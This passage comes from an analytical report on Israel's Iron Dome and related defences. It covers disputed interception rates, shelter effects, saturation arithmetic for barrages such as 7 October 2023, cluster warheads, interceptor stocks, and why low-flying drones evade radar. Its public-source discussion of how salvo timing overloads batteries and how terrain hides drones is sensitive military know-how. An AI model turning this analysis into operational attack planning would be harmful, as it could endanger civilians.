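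| | 2006, Lebanon | 2008–09, Gaza | 2012, Gaza | 2014, Gaza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockets reaching Israel | 3,970 | 617 | 1,354 | 2,968 |
| Deaths from rockets | 42 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Wounded by rockets | 1,489 | 141 | 240 | 83 |
| Damage claims | 26,653 | 1,475 | 3,921 | 3,450 |
| Claims per rocket | 6.71 | 2.39 | 2.90 | 1.16 |
| Average blast area (relative) | 8.87 | 5.12 | 5.62 | 6.05 |

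Some of these numbers are estimates, because the sources often count rockets and mortar shells together and Armstrong had to split them. The last row corrects for warhead size. A blast's radius grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, and its area grows with the square of the radius, so a warhead twice as heavy damages about 1.59 times the area.

Armstrong divided the 2014 figure of 1.16 claims per rocket by the 2006 figure of 6.71, then multiplied by 8.87/6.05 to allow for the smaller warheads in 2014. The result is 0.25, so rockets in 2014 caused 75 percent less damage than expected for their size. The same calculation against 2008–2009 gives 0.41, a fall of 59 percent. He therefore estimates that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of all hazardous rockets in 2014.

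Damage per rocket in 2012 was 32 percent lower than in 2006 but 10 percent higher than in 2008–2009. Depending on the baseline, Iron Dome may have stopped a third of the hazardous rockets or hardly any. Most of the drop in claims between 2006 and 2012 that Rubin credited to Iron Dome had happened by early 2009, two years before the first battery went into service.

Armstrong found two other oddities in the 2012 figures. There were 68 damage claims for every reported hit on an urban area, against 29 in both 2006 and 2014. At the usual rate, that many claims would imply between 147 and 209 hits, rather than the 58 reported. Falling debris from interceptions also generates claims, but 2014 had more interceptions and fewer claims, so debris can't be the whole explanation. The second oddity is that 35 percent of the rockets that arrived in 2012 were supposedly threatening, compared with 23 or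 24 percent in the other two campaigns. At those rates there would have been 307 to 326 threatening rockets rather than 479. The excess may have been harmless rockets headed for a safety margin around the towns, which Iron Dome would have been credited with stopping.

The interception rate for 2012 ranges from 32 to 88 percent, depending on which of these corrections one accepts. Armstrong thinks Postol's 5 percent looks too low and Lloyd's 30 to 40 percent is plausible for that year.

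Of the two suspected errors, undercounting hits would distort the interception rate much more than overcounting threatening rockets, as the official figures for 2022 show. They imply that 40 percent of the rockets reaching Israel were threatening, a higher share than in 2012. The National Interest takes this as a sign that the rockets were accurate, but wide safety margins would produce the same number. If only a quarter were really threatening, removing the 148 harmless rockets from both the interceptions and the total would lower the rate from 97 percent to 95. But if 50 rockets had got through that week instead of 12, the rate would have been 87 percent of the 392 rockets counted as threatening, so anyone checking an interception rate should start with the hits.

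Armstrong's 59 to 75 percent for 2014 and the official 90 percent have different denominators. Armstrong's includes all hazardous rockets, even those heading for places without a battery. If interceptors destroyed 91 percent of the rockets they engaged, and crews engaged 65 to 82 percent of the hazardous ones, then interceptors destroyed 59 to 75 percent of all hazardous rockets. Shapir's 77 percent, reached by a completely different method, is just above that range. For 2014, at least, the official rate is compatible with the damage on the ground.

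Armstrong describes the method's limits. It infers what happened in each campaign from the rockets fired and the losses that resulted. Northern Israel in 2006 and the south in 2008 had different populations and faced different attackers. His second correction for warheads, which uses only their weight, narrows the estimate for 2014 to 61–66 percent and leaves 2012 at about zero. The data come from Israeli authorities, so the calculation tests whether their numbers agree with each other and can't detect false numbers that are consistent. It also can't explain why Iron Dome did so much better in 2014. By then Israel had twice as many batteries, newer software and more experienced crews, any of which could be the reason.

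### What shelters and offensives did

In 2014 there were 1,725 damage claims for every death, compared with 635 in 2006, so something besides interception was preventing deaths. Armstrong estimates that better shelters and warnings cut deaths in 2014 by 63 to 72 percent and casualties by 57 to 75 percent, in addition to the effect of the interceptors. The estimated reductions for 2012 are smaller, at 19 to 37 percent for deaths and 0 to 36 percent for casualties.

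Interceptions prevented 122 to 250 casualties and $42 to $86 million of damage in 2014. The improved shelters and warnings prevented another 113 to 252 casualties. For 2012, Armstrong credits the interceptors with preventing at most 115 casualties and $6.9 million of damage. He also estimates that rockets would have caused about 4,500 casualties in 2014, instead of 85, if there had been no interceptors, no shelters of any kind and no air strikes destroying rockets in Gaza. The 4,500 figure is the product of several rough estimates, so it indicates only the general scale.

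Few of the prevented casualties would have been deaths. Rockets killed two people in 2014, so a rate of 59 to 75 percent means that five to eight would have died without Iron Dome, and that it saved three to six lives. Rubin's figure of about 50, which also covers 2012, is much larger because he credits the interceptors with deaths prevented by better shelters and smaller warheads. The lower estimate assumes that people already have the shelters. The same interception rate would save many more lives in a war with heavier rockets or among people without shelters.

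According to Shapir's figures from Israel's ambulance service, it treated 836 people during the 2014 fighting. Rocket fragments wounded 36 of them, broken glass wounded 33, 159 hurt themselves running for shelter, and 581 had anxiety. A higher interception rate would do little to prevent the last two kinds of harm, because the siren sounds whether or not the interceptor hits.

Armstrong also compares interception with attacking Gaza to destroy the rockets on the ground. The table shows the cost of preventing one civilian casualty.

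| | 2008–09 | 2012 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military operation | $3.0 million | $1.6 million | $19.3 million |
| Interceptors | None in service | $1.7–6.8 million | $0.4–1.2 million |

The army also had 4.67 soldiers killed or wounded in the 2014 offensive for each civilian casualty the offensive prevented. Destroying 3,000 rockets in Gaza prevented few civilian casualties because each rocket, if fired, had only about an 8 percent chance of heading for a target and getting past Iron Dome, and most that got through would have landed where people were in shelters. The 2012 operation, which used air strikes without a ground assault, had the fewest military casualties of the three.

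The comparison somewhat favors the interceptors. It counts only the cost of replacing missiles, leaving out Iron Dome's development and batteries. It also measures the offensives only by the rocket casualties they prevented, although Israel had other aims in 2014, such as destroying tunnels. Armstrong found that only ground troops reduced the firing. The rate fell from 142 rockets a day during the air phase of the 2014 war to 90 a day after the ground assault began, and from 45 to 20 a day in 2009.

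### The records that would settle it

According to Shapir, a proper evaluation requires knowing how many rockets the groups fired and at which targets, which of those targets a battery was protecting at the time, and when each battery was out of action. It also requires the number of interceptors fired at each engaged rocket and how many of them failed, along with a record of where every rocket came down and what it damaged, including in open country. He thought an independent body within the defence establishment should do the evaluation.

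Even that would leave Postol's question open if the army alone decided which warheads it had destroyed. Inspectors could answer it by picking 100 claimed interceptions at random, using the radar tracks to find the wreckage, and checking whether each warhead had exploded in the air or reached the ground live. If the true success rate were 90 percent, the sample would show it to within about six percentage points, which is enough to rule out 40 percent, let alone 5. The choice has to be random because the casings in news photographs come mostly from streets and gardens, and a collection of those would make any defence look bad.

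The army must already have much of this. Ynetnews reported in 2022 that the army investigates every failed interception, and the radar stores the tracks. Israel's tax authority, a civilian agency, holds the damage claims. Comparing the dates and places of those claims with the times and places of announced interceptions would show whether buildings kept getting hit in towns where Iron Dome had supposedly stopped the rockets, and it wouldn't require anyone to reveal how a Tamir works.

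## Large barrages and the limits of capacity

An interception rate averaged over a whole war can obscure short periods when the launchers were empty. An attack saturates a defence when it includes more threatening projectiles, at once or in a short time, than the defence can engage. A projectile is threatening if the system judges that it is heading for a defended area. Shapir (2011) argued in *How Many Domes Does Beer Sheva Need?* that better equipment and training can raise the number of rockets a battery can handle, but that some rockets will always get through when an attack exceeds that number.

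A defence has three limits of this kind:

- The guidance limit is how many rockets one battery can engage at the same moment. An attacker can exceed it within seconds.
- The magazine limit is how many interceptors stand ready on the launchers. Exceeding it takes minutes or hours.
- The stock limit is how many interceptors the country has left, including what its factories can add. Exceeding it takes days or weeks.

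Rockets also get through where no battery is in range. That isn't saturation, because a single rocket would have got through too.

### Engaging many rockets at once

Israel has not published how many interceptors Iron Dome can guide at once. The National's *Israel's Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals* (2025) repeats a claim that the system can assess more than 1,000 airborne targets at once. The article may be unreliable on figures, since it wrongly places the 735 interceptions of 2014 in 2021. Engaging a target is also much harder than assessing it, because the battery must guide an interceptor toward it for several seconds.

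*Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) treats a naval version of this problem as a queue, in which an incoming missile gets through if its wait to be engaged is longer than its remaining flight time.

Suppose an Iron Dome battery can engage ten rockets at once and each engagement takes 12 seconds, ten for the Tamir's flight and two to check the result. Forty threatening rockets come into range together, and each stays worth engaging for 20 seconds. The battery engages the first ten immediately and the next ten after 12 seconds. It could not engage more until 24 seconds, which is too late, so 20 rockets land unopposed. At two interceptors per rocket, the battery has fired only 40 missiles, half of those on its launchers. If the same 40 rockets arrived evenly over a minute, the battery could engage them all. The figures of ten rockets and 12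 seconds are invented, but the example shows why attackers try to make their rockets arrive together.

The C-RAM gun can fire at only one target at a time. In the earlier example, a mortar shell falling alone had about one chance in twelve of getting through ten seconds of fire. If two shells fall together and the gun splits the ten seconds equally between them, each has more than one chance in four of getting through.

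### When the launchers are empty

A battery's launchers hold 60 to 80 interceptors, enough for 30 to 40 threatening rockets if crews fire two at each. If one rocket in four is threatening, attackers have to fire 120 to 160 rockets to use up the battery's interceptors.

The table shows how a battery with 80 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success, performs beyond that point. In one case, the crew fires two at every threatening rocket until it runs out of interceptors. In the other, it spreads them as evenly as possible, with at most two per rocket.

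| Rockets fired | Threatening | Get through, two each until empty | Get through, spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 | 40 | 1.6 (4%) | 1.6 (4%) |
| 200 | 50 | 11.6 (23%) | 5.2 (10%) |
| 240 | 60 | 21.6 (36%) | 8.8 (15%) |
| 320 | 80 | 41.6 (52%) | 16 (20%) |
| 480 | 120 | 81.6 (68%) | 56 (47%) |

If the crew keeps firing two interceptors at each rocket, increasing the attack by a quarter, from 160 rockets to 200, multiplies the hits by seven. Spreading the interceptors evenly across all 200 rockets more than halves the hits, but the crew would have to know how many rockets were coming when the first one appeared.

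When a barrage exceeds a battery's capacity, hits rise by a larger proportion if the interceptor is better. Suppose two batteries can each engage 40 rockets, and one stops 95 percent of them while the other stops 50 percent. When the number of threatening rockets rises from 40 to 60, hits on the area behind the better battery rise from 2 to 22, while hits behind the worse one double from 20 to 40. The better battery still stops more rockets in both attacks, but people used to 2 hits will be much less prepared for 22 than people used to 20 will be for 40.

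### Armstrong's model

Armstrong described this effect in his 2014 model of Iron Dome, calling systems with higher interception rates more "fragile" when overloaded. The model grew out of equations for naval battles, according to *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy* (Templin, 2021), a thesis on how many missiles warships should fire in their own defence. In those equations, each fleet fires a salvo, the other shoots down what it can, and the rest hit. In Armstrong's version, militants fire salvos of rockets, only a fraction of which are accurate enough to hit anything. The defence fires interceptors at the accurate ones, and shelters reduce the harm from those that get through.

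Salvo size matters more than the total number of rockets. Suppose the militants have 1,500 rockets, a third of them accurate, and the defence can engage at most 20 per salvo and stops 85 percent of those. If the militants fire 30 at a time, each salvo contains ten accurate rockets and the defence engages them all, so 75 get through in total. If they fire 150 at a time, each salvo contains 50 accurate rockets and the defence cannot engage 30 of them, so 330 get through in total.

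Armstrong also built a version of the model that allows for chance. A salvo of 60 rockets contains 20 accurate ones on average, exactly as many as this defence can engage, but about one such salvo in six will contain 24 or more. Some salvos therefore overload the defence even when the average salvo of the same size does not.

A large salvo is hard to assemble because a hundred launchers have to be in place before the signal to fire, and aircraft can find them while they wait, whereas a crew with one rocket can set it up, fire and run. Armstrong concluded that Gaza's militants could have done far more damage in 2012 by grouping their rockets, but that Israeli strikes may have made this difficult.

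Armstrong also considered attacks on the batteries and found them unlikely to be worthwhile with inaccurate rockets. If rockets scatter evenly over 10 square km and one has to land within 50 m of the radar to damage it, the attacker needs about 1,300 rockets per hit on average. The same rockets aimed at a city would do harm almost wherever they fell. He acknowledged that guided weapons would reverse this conclusion.

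If the computer mistakes a tenth of the harmless rockets for threats, the battery's 80 interceptors run out in an attack of about 120 rockets instead of 160.

Armstrong estimated that if Iron Dome performed as Israel claimed in November 2012, it prevented 1,778 casualties and $80 million of property damage. It also made destroying rockets in Gaza before launch about one-eighth as valuable, because most of those rockets would have done no harm if launched.

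A short calculation reproduces the casualty figure. Rockets killed or wounded 245 people in 2012, and the army counted 58 hits on urban areas, or 4.2 casualties per hit. Another 421 hits at that rate would have caused 1,778 more casualties. In general, a defence with interception rate r prevents r/(1−r) times the casualties that actually occurred. The table applies this formula to both casualties and damage, using the rival estimates for 2012.

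| Interception rate | Casualties prevented | Damage prevented | Fall in the value of pre-emptive strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% (army's count of hits) | 1,778 | $80 million | 8 times |
| 79% (police count of hits) | 946 | $43 million | 5 times |
| 30–40% (Lloyd) | 105–163 | $5–7 million | 1.4–1.7 times |
| 5% (Postol) | 13 | $0.6 million | 1.05 times |

The estimate is therefore extremely sensitive to the disputed number of hits. Armstrong later estimated from damage claims that the system prevented at most 115 casualties, which is in line with Lloyd's range. In *Iron Dome*, a 2018 article for The National Interest, Armstrong called the system's value perhaps largely symbolic in 2012 and considerable in 2014.

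### Which limit failed?

The table gives the most likely reason why rockets or missiles got through in the best-known attacks.

| Attack | Size | Most likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beersheba, 20 August 2011 | 7 to 11 rockets together | Ordinary misses |
| Gaza, November 2012 | 1,506 in eight days | Ordinary misses, with low stocks possible |
| Gaza, first day of May 2021 fighting | About 470 | Ordinary misses and a faulty battery |
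| Gaza, morning of 7 October 2023 | About 3,700 in four hours | Too few batteries, then empty launchers |
| Hezbollah, autumn 2024 | Up to about 250 a day | Ordinary misses |
| Hezbollah, March 2026 | No reliable count | Launches too close to the border |
| Iran, March 2026 | Over 400 missiles in under four weeks | Ordinary misses and cluster warheads |

The volley at Beersheba is the usual first example of saturation. According to a Daily Alert (2011) summary of a Haaretz report, Palestinian crews saw how well the batteries at Ashkelon and Beersheba worked and began aiming more often at towns without one. When they fired at Beersheba, they launched seven rockets almost simultaneously. Iron Dome intercepted five, and one of the other two killed a resident. BESA Center's *Iron Dome in Action* (2011) gives a press count of 11 launches, but Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel under fire*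 (2011) lists two hits in the city that day, which fits seven rockets and five interceptions.

Seven rockets would have needed 14 interceptors, less than a quarter of what Shapir says a battery carried. A shortage of interceptors was therefore not the problem unless earlier fire had already emptied the magazine. The guidance limit is a possible explanation, but it isn't needed, because at the 75 percent success rate reported for 2011, at least one of seven rockets would get through in about 87 percent of such volleys. Shapir added that a battery doesn't protect all of its nominal 150 square km equally, and Beersheba alone covers 117.5 square km.

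Elsewhere that week, Israel did not intercept rockets fired at Ashdod, Kiryat Gat and Kiryat Malachi because it had only two batteries.

StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Running Dry* (2012), a weak source, argued that in November 2012 Israel might have run out of Tamir interceptors before Hamas ran out of rockets, of which it supposedly had 12,000. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman has reported that the interceptors did run out. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says that five batteries fired only 500 interceptors to destroy 421 rockets. If Israel had used interceptors at the same rate against Hamas's remaining 10,500 rockets as against the first 1,500, it would have needed about 3,500 more. The worry about running out was therefore reasonable.

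The army's figures don't fit the claim that interceptors ran out completely, though. At the average rate of fire, a day without interceptors would have produced about 60 hits on urban areas, more than the 58 the army counted in all eight days. The police count of 109 is more consistent with a gap in interception. The stock may well have run low, but a total failure lasting a day or more is hard to reconcile with either count.

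The Washington Institute's figures also suggest that crews fired 1.2 interceptors for each rocket destroyed in November, down from 2.2 in March 2012. That would nearly double the number of rockets a battery could engage before reloading. But the November ratio assumes that crews fired 500 interceptors to destroy 421 rockets. The 500 may really be the number of rockets engaged, because 421 is 84 percent of 500 and the institute gives 84 percent as the interception rate. The institute also relays an official Israeli claim that concentrated fire and rapidly repeated salvos had failed to get past the system.

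StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Overwhelmed* (2019) calls the fighting of May 2019 the first deliberate attempt to overload a battery, but the volley at Beersheba and the salvos of 2012 were earlier attempts. The article attributes the 14 percent of threatening rockets that got through to concentrated fire, though a badly positioned battery or ordinary misses could have produced the same figure.

If the usual share of rockets were threatening, about 120 of the 470 fired on the first day of the May 2021 fighting would have needed intercepting, which would have required some 240 interceptors. Israel had nine batteries in 2014, with 540 to 720 interceptors on their launchers, so it probably had enough for the day even without reloading. Local saturation is still possible, because rockets concentrate on a few cities and not every battery can reach them. However, a known fault at Ashkelon explains the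 leaks there without saturation. The official interception rate of about 90 percent over the next ten days, though disputed in its details, doesn't suggest that the defence had run out of interceptors.

### The morning of 7 October 2023

The attack of 7 October is the clearest case of a barrage exceeding a defence's capacity. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reported that Hamas fired 3,700 rockets in the first four hours and that Iron Dome failed to intercept half of them. Israel National News reported that about 1,000 of the 3,700 were aimed at the communities and army posts around Gaza and that the defence intercepted about 500 of those. The "half" probably refers to this group rather than to all 3,700, and most of the other rockets may have been heading for open ground or other parts of the country.

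Estimates for the whole day also differ. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* gives 3,889 rockets and mortar shells, and JNS's *How Hamas tried to pin down the Israeli Air Force* gives 4,500.

According to Israel National News, Israel had only "a few" batteries in the south that morning and another in the centre, and quickly deployed one more at Ashdod. Yemen Shabab's *Israeli investigation how did the Iron Dome collapse in the first hours* relays a Channel 12 report that the batteries ran out of missiles within hours and that the gunmen who had crossed the border kept crews from reloading.

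Those accounts fit the arithmetic. A thousand threatening rockets in four hours is about four a minute, well within the guidance limit in the invented example above, although the opening volleys were much denser than average. But at two interceptors per rocket, the batteries would fire more than eight a minute, and five full batteries of 80 would be empty in about 48 minutes. Five hundred interceptions need at least 500 interceptors, the full load of six to eight batteries. A few batteries could have managed that only by reloading, so either some trucks reached them or the figure of 500 is too high.

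Armstrong's obstacle to large salvos had disappeared, too. Hamas prepared its launchers before the fighting began, while no Israeli aircraft were hunting them.

Ynet's *Flying blind* reports that the air force's own inquiry led it to plan more batteries and faster resupply. These measures would help only if the batteries were on duty near Gaza and the roads were open, and neither condition held on 7 October.

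### Hezbollah

In 2018 Armstrong estimated that Hezbollah had 120,000 rockets, enough to severely strain Israel's interceptors. If a quarter of them were threatening and each required one interceptor, Israel would need 30,000. StrategyPage credits Iron Dome with 2,100 interceptions in its first eight years.

Rocket fire in the autumn 2024 war did not reach that scale. On 24 November, one of the heaviest days, Hezbollah fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles. If the usual share were threatening, that would be about 60 in a day, which two batteries could engage without reloading. The rocket that killed Safaa Awad in Shfaram six days earlier came in a volley of four, too few to saturate a full battery.

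In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a Hezbollah rocket killed Nuriel Dubin, a 27-year-old resident of the village of Margaliot. Margaliot lies beside the Lebanese border, where rockets can be fired from inside Iron Dome's minimum range, so her death is poor evidence that Hezbollah had overloaded the batteries.

### Warheads that split up

Iran multiplied the number of targets without launching more missiles. Armstrong notes in *Michael Armstrong discusses missile defences in the Middle East* (2026) that some Iranian missiles that year carried dozens of small explosives (bomblets) instead of one large warhead. Lappin writes in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* that the missile releases them just under 10 km up. The lower layers of Israel's defences seem to become much less effective once the bomblets have scattered.

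Lappin compares the destructive power of one bomblet with that of a 122 mm rocket, which Iron Dome was built to stop. Bomblets are difficult to intercept because there are so many of them. If a missile releases 24 bomblets and a crew fires two Tamir interceptors at each, one missile uses up 48 interceptors, and two missiles empty a battery. The bomblets are also small, close together and only seconds from the ground.

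Israel therefore tries to destroy the missile with Arrow before it releases its bomblets. This avoids the problem at the lower layers but uses more of a scarcer interceptor. The military claimed in late March that it had intercepted 92 percent of more than 400 missiles and that only four had hit directly. That count presumably leaves out many bomblets, so it is a poor measure of the harm cluster warheads did.

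### Running out, and making more

The best-supported reports of shortages concern the upper layers, not Tamirs. During the June 2025 war, The New York Times reported that Israel was firing interceptors at Iranian ballistic missiles faster than it could make them. In 2026, Drop Site News' *Israeli Missile Interceptors Have Dwindled to "Double Digits"* quoted an unnamed Trump administration official as saying that Israel had fewer than a hundred ballistic missile interceptors left on the eve of the ceasefire. The report rests on a single source. It also described Israeli officers as having become much more selective about what they shot at, which is consistent with the firing rule when each remaining interceptor becomes more valuable.

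Armstrong wrote in the war's first days that the United States would probably start running out of interceptors in about four weeks, and that Qatar reportedly had enough for four days. Those figures are for Patriot and similar missiles.

A defender can also make its interceptors last longer by destroying launchers, although Armstrong's work on Gaza suggests that air strikes alone hardly reduce the rate of fire. The Israeli military reported the opposite in 2026, saying that Iranian launches at Israel had fallen by 80 to 90 percent, to about ten a day. Both claims may be right, because large missile launchers are easier to find than rocket rails hidden in Gaza. Iran may also have been saving missiles, which would lower the launch rate even if it lost no launchers.

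Detecting the threat earlier is a cheaper way to save interceptors. Templin finds that a warship can use fewer missiles per target mainly by gaining time for another attempt. For Iron Dome, this works only against rockets fired from tens of kilometres away.

Rafael began expanding Tamir production almost as soon as the system entered combat, opening a second line after August 2011. American factories later began production as well, and a plant in Arizona reached full production by July 2015. After the attack of October 2023, the United States lent Israel some of its own Iron Dome equipment. Later that month Rafael and its American partner, Raytheon, announced a $33 million plant in East Camden, Arkansas, and they broke ground in February 2024. The plant was intended first to supply the US Marine Corps, so not all of its output adds to Israel's stock.

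Neither country publishes how many Tamirs its factories make, but the war gives a rough idea of demand. If Hamas and Hezbollah fired 40,000 rockets between October 2023 and May 2026, as Rafael's chairman said, and a quarter of them were threatening, Israel needed about 10,000 interceptors at one per rocket and 20,000 at two. That is 320 to 650 a month over 31 months, enough to fill four to eight batteries each month. But much of the fire came in the first weeks and in the autumn of 2024, when no factory could have kept up, so Israel must have met those peaks largely from missiles it had already stockpiled.

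## Slow drones against systems built for ballistic rockets

A larger stock of Tamirs helps only against targets that the crew has detected and recognised as hostile. Rockets are fairly easy to detect and recognise because they climb fast, follow a predictable path and look like little else in the sky. An attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. Long-range types have wings and a small engine and cruise at about 50 m/s, roughly a ninth of the launch speed of the 20 km rocket in the earlier examples. Quadcopters, which have four rotors, are usually smaller and slower.

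### What goes wrong between detection and assessment

A low-flying drone can spend most of its flight where no radar on the ground can detect it. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low objects. Over flat ground, a radar can detect a target out to about 4.1 × (√a + √b) km, where a and b are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar 5 m up could detect a drone at 50 m from 38 km away, while a rocket at a peak height of 5 km would be above the radar's horizon from 300 km away.

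Hills make low-flying drones much harder to detect. A ridge that stands 5 km from the radar and rises 200 m above it hides everything less than 400 m above the radar at a distance of 10 km. A rocket climbs above that height within seconds. A drone flying close to the ground stays hidden until it reaches the ridge, and at 50 m/s it is then 100 seconds from the radar.

The radar also has to distinguish the drone from trees, traffic and birds. It does this partly by speed, which it measures from the change in the echo's frequency. This change reveals only motion towards or away from the radar. A drone flying at 50 m/s at 60 degrees to the radar's line of sight approaches at just 25 m/s, close to the speed of a fast bird. A filter that discarded everything slower than 30 m/s would keep every rocket but also discard this drone. Without the filter, the crew sees the birds too. Fabian reports in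 *IAF says over 150 enemy drones intercepted during war* that Israeli crews with their radars on high sensitivity repeatedly mistook birds for suspicious aircraft.

Systems built for ballistic rockets have trouble tracking drones because drones can turn. If a radar loses a coasting rocket for a few seconds, the computer can extend the old track and find it again. A drone that disappears for ten minutes may be anywhere within 30 km of its last known position. Because the drone can turn, the computer also can't predict where it will hit until its final dive, only the region it can still reach. This leaves almost no basis for selective engagement, so the defence has to treat any hostile drone that could reach a town as a threat.

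The decision to fire at a drone depends on whose it is. Friendly aircraft don't follow ballistic paths, so "fire at anything on a ballistic path that will land in a defended area" was a safe rule near a border. But Israel flies many drones of its own, and they look much like Hezbollah's on a radar screen, which is how crews came to shoot down the army's Skylarks. The air force told Fabian in 2024 that nothing in its air defences is automatic, and that soldiers identify every target and launch every interceptor by hand to protect friendly aircraft and save missiles. This official account agrees with the Iron Dome officers who denied having an autopilot.

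Even a correctly identified enemy drone may not be worth a missile. Ynet's *Hezbollah drones create a complex battlefield in northern Israel* describes a Hezbollah camera drone that the military tracked and chose not to shoot down because it carried no weapon. Hezbollah published the drone's footage, which alarmed the public.

Hitting a drone is often the easiest part of the interception because the drone is slow. The Jerusalem Post's *US Army tests Iron Dome interceptor missile against drones* reports that a Tamir interceptor destroyed a target drone in an American trial. Confirming a hit is harder than with a rocket, because a drone disappears from the radar screen whether it crashes or drops behind a hill.

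### Hezbollah's drones and the Binyamina base

By early June 2024, Israel's ground-based systems had shot down more than 150 drones since the war began, according to Fabian, and fighter jets had shot down many more. Most came from Lebanon and flew only as far as army posts and villages along the border. The main problem is detecting and identifying them. A drone takes 160 seconds to fly 8 km, compared with 28.5 seconds for the Qassam in the earlier example, but hills can hide it for most of that time, and the crew still has to decide what it is.

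Hezbollah also used drones as decoys. In the spring of 2024 it sent two towards the base of Sky Dew, an observation balloon that helps Israel's air defences look for low-flying aircraft. Calcalist reported that the defences shot down the decoy while the other drone got through along a different route.

The worst case came on 13 October 2024. According to the air force's initial findings, reported in *Of 1,200 drones fired at Israel during war, 221 got through* (Berman, 2024), Hezbollah fired rockets at northern Israel and Haifa and launched three drones. The navy shot down one and Iron Dome another. Jets and helicopters chased the third and fired at it twice, and electronic jamming failed to throw it off course. It then disappeared from radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed.

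The drone flew on for about half an hour, which at 50 m/s is 90 km, enough to reach most of northern Israel. It reappeared on radar for about a minute, but nobody recognised it among the hundreds of objects, including birds, that fly just above the buildings. Residents of Yokneam saw it pass over their houses and told the police. All Israel News reports that the police passed this on at 7:08 p.m., that the air force unit took the drone for an Israeli aircraft, and that the police closed the matter at about 7:12. Three minutes later the drone hit the dining hall of an army training base near Binyamina, where no siren had sounded, killing four soldiers and wounding 58.

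The crews made three mistakes that a better interceptor would not have corrected. They assessed a lost track as a crash, missed the drone when it came back, and then labelled it friendly. The last mistake is the reverse of shooting down a friendly Skylark, and a crew that takes more care to avoid one of these two errors will make more of the other.

Afterwards the air force changed its rules. It now assumes that a drone it has lost track of is still flying until someone finds evidence of a crash, and it sounds sirens over wider areas. It says these changes mean more false alarms.

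### Why Iran's drones are easier

A drone from Iran has to fly at least 1,000 km to reach Israel, which takes more than five hours at 50 m/s. When Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles on the night of 13–14 April 2024, Israel and its allies detected the drones hours ahead, and Fabian reports that none entered Israeli airspace. Fighter pilots could fly out and look down on the drones, which hills hide much less from above. The drones crossed long stretches of desert, so debris was unlikely to hurt anyone and few friendly drones were in the way. A crew that loses a drone over the desert also has hours to find it again.

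A ship can also move the defence forward. The Israeli navy has a version of Iron Dome on its four newest corvettes. In April 2024 one of them shot down a drone near Eilat, on the Red Sea, in the naval version's first combat interception.

A long flight gives defenders more time to stop a drone only if they are watching for it. In July 2024 a drone from Yemen flew the 270 km from Israel's southern tip to Tel Aviv without being stopped and killed a man there, and in early October one launched from Iraq killed two soldiers, according to ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones*. Both drones came alone or nearly alone, when no large attack had put every pilot on alert.

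The highest interception rate Israel has claimed against drones comes from the June 2025 war with Iran. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) puts it at over 99 percent. The ministry credits upgrades to Iron Dome and David's Sling, a "breakthrough" test of Iron Dome against drone swarms that March, and the layers of defence working together. But aircraft shot down many of the drones far from Israel, and the ministry doesn't separate those interceptions from Iron Dome's. In an invented example consistent with the ministry's claim, if Iran sent 1,000 drones, aircraft stopped 990, and Iron Dome stopped five of the other ten, the overall rate would be 99.5 percent but Iron Dome's would be 50 percent.

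### The gun against drones

In some ways a drone is an easier target for the C-RAM gun than a mortar shell. It takes 40 seconds to fly the last 2,000 m, against about 13 for the shell, and it breaks easily. The table uses the earlier assumptions about the gun's spread of fire and assumes that the drone's area, as seen from the gun, is 0.2 square metres, about 18 times that of a 120 mm shell. The sideways shift is how far the drone moves off its predicted path if it begins a moderate turn, at half the acceleration of gravity, just as the gun fires.

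| Drone's distance | Time left | Expected hits per second, flying straight | Sideways shift if it turns | Radius the rounds cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 m | 40 s | 1.2 | 8 m | 2 m |
| 1,000 m | 20 s | 5 | 2 m | 1 m |
| 500 m | 10 s | 19 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

A short burst at 1,000 m should be enough against a drone that flies straight, but a drone that keeps turning can make the rounds miss until it is about 500 m away. This may be what Stars and Stripes (2021) means by saying that drones "can be flown to evade C-RAM fire". If the drone approaches low, the gun also has to fire at a low angle. For a drone 100 m up and 1,000 m away, that angle is only 6 degrees above the horizontal, and rounds that miss burst at most about 200 m above whatever lies beyond.

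The gun at the American embassy in Baghdad shot down an armed drone on 6 July 2021. Militias had sent at least five attack drones against bases used by the coalition in the first half of that year. The War Zone's *Video Emerges Of Centurion Cannon And Missile Repelling Drone Attack In Iraq* describes footage, reportedly from near the Ain al-Asad air base, in which a Centurion gun shoots down one drone and a missile destroys another.

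The attacks then grew, and from August 2023 to April 2024 one US Army brigade in Iraq and Syria faced more than 170. Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight* calls the one-way drone the attackers' weapon of choice. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) says the air force needed several attempts to station its fighters where they could detect drones heading for the nearby base at al-Tanf. Its first interception there went well, but the second did not.

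In March 2026 the embassy's gun fired almost daily. Iraqi security sources told Reuters that militias launched at least five drones in the 17 March attack, more than the three the witness saw. The gun then fired less often. On 28 April it fired for the first time in about 20 days, at a drone over the Green Zone, and either missed or broke off the engagement, according to a security source quoted in Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone* (2026). Drones were still coming in the autumn. *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports an interception near the Green Zone on 27 October.

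### How many get through

The published rates are for whole defences, combining aircraft, guns and missiles. Airwars cites The Washington Post's count for an American logistics compound in Baghdad, and The Signal's *Iran war reveals how drones are changing the battlefield* (2026) gives the count for Kuwait.

| Attack | Drones | Stopped | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Israel, three days of heavy fighting with Hezbollah | 16 | 11 | 69% |
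| Israel, all fronts, October 2023 to October 2024 | 1,200 | 979 | 82% |
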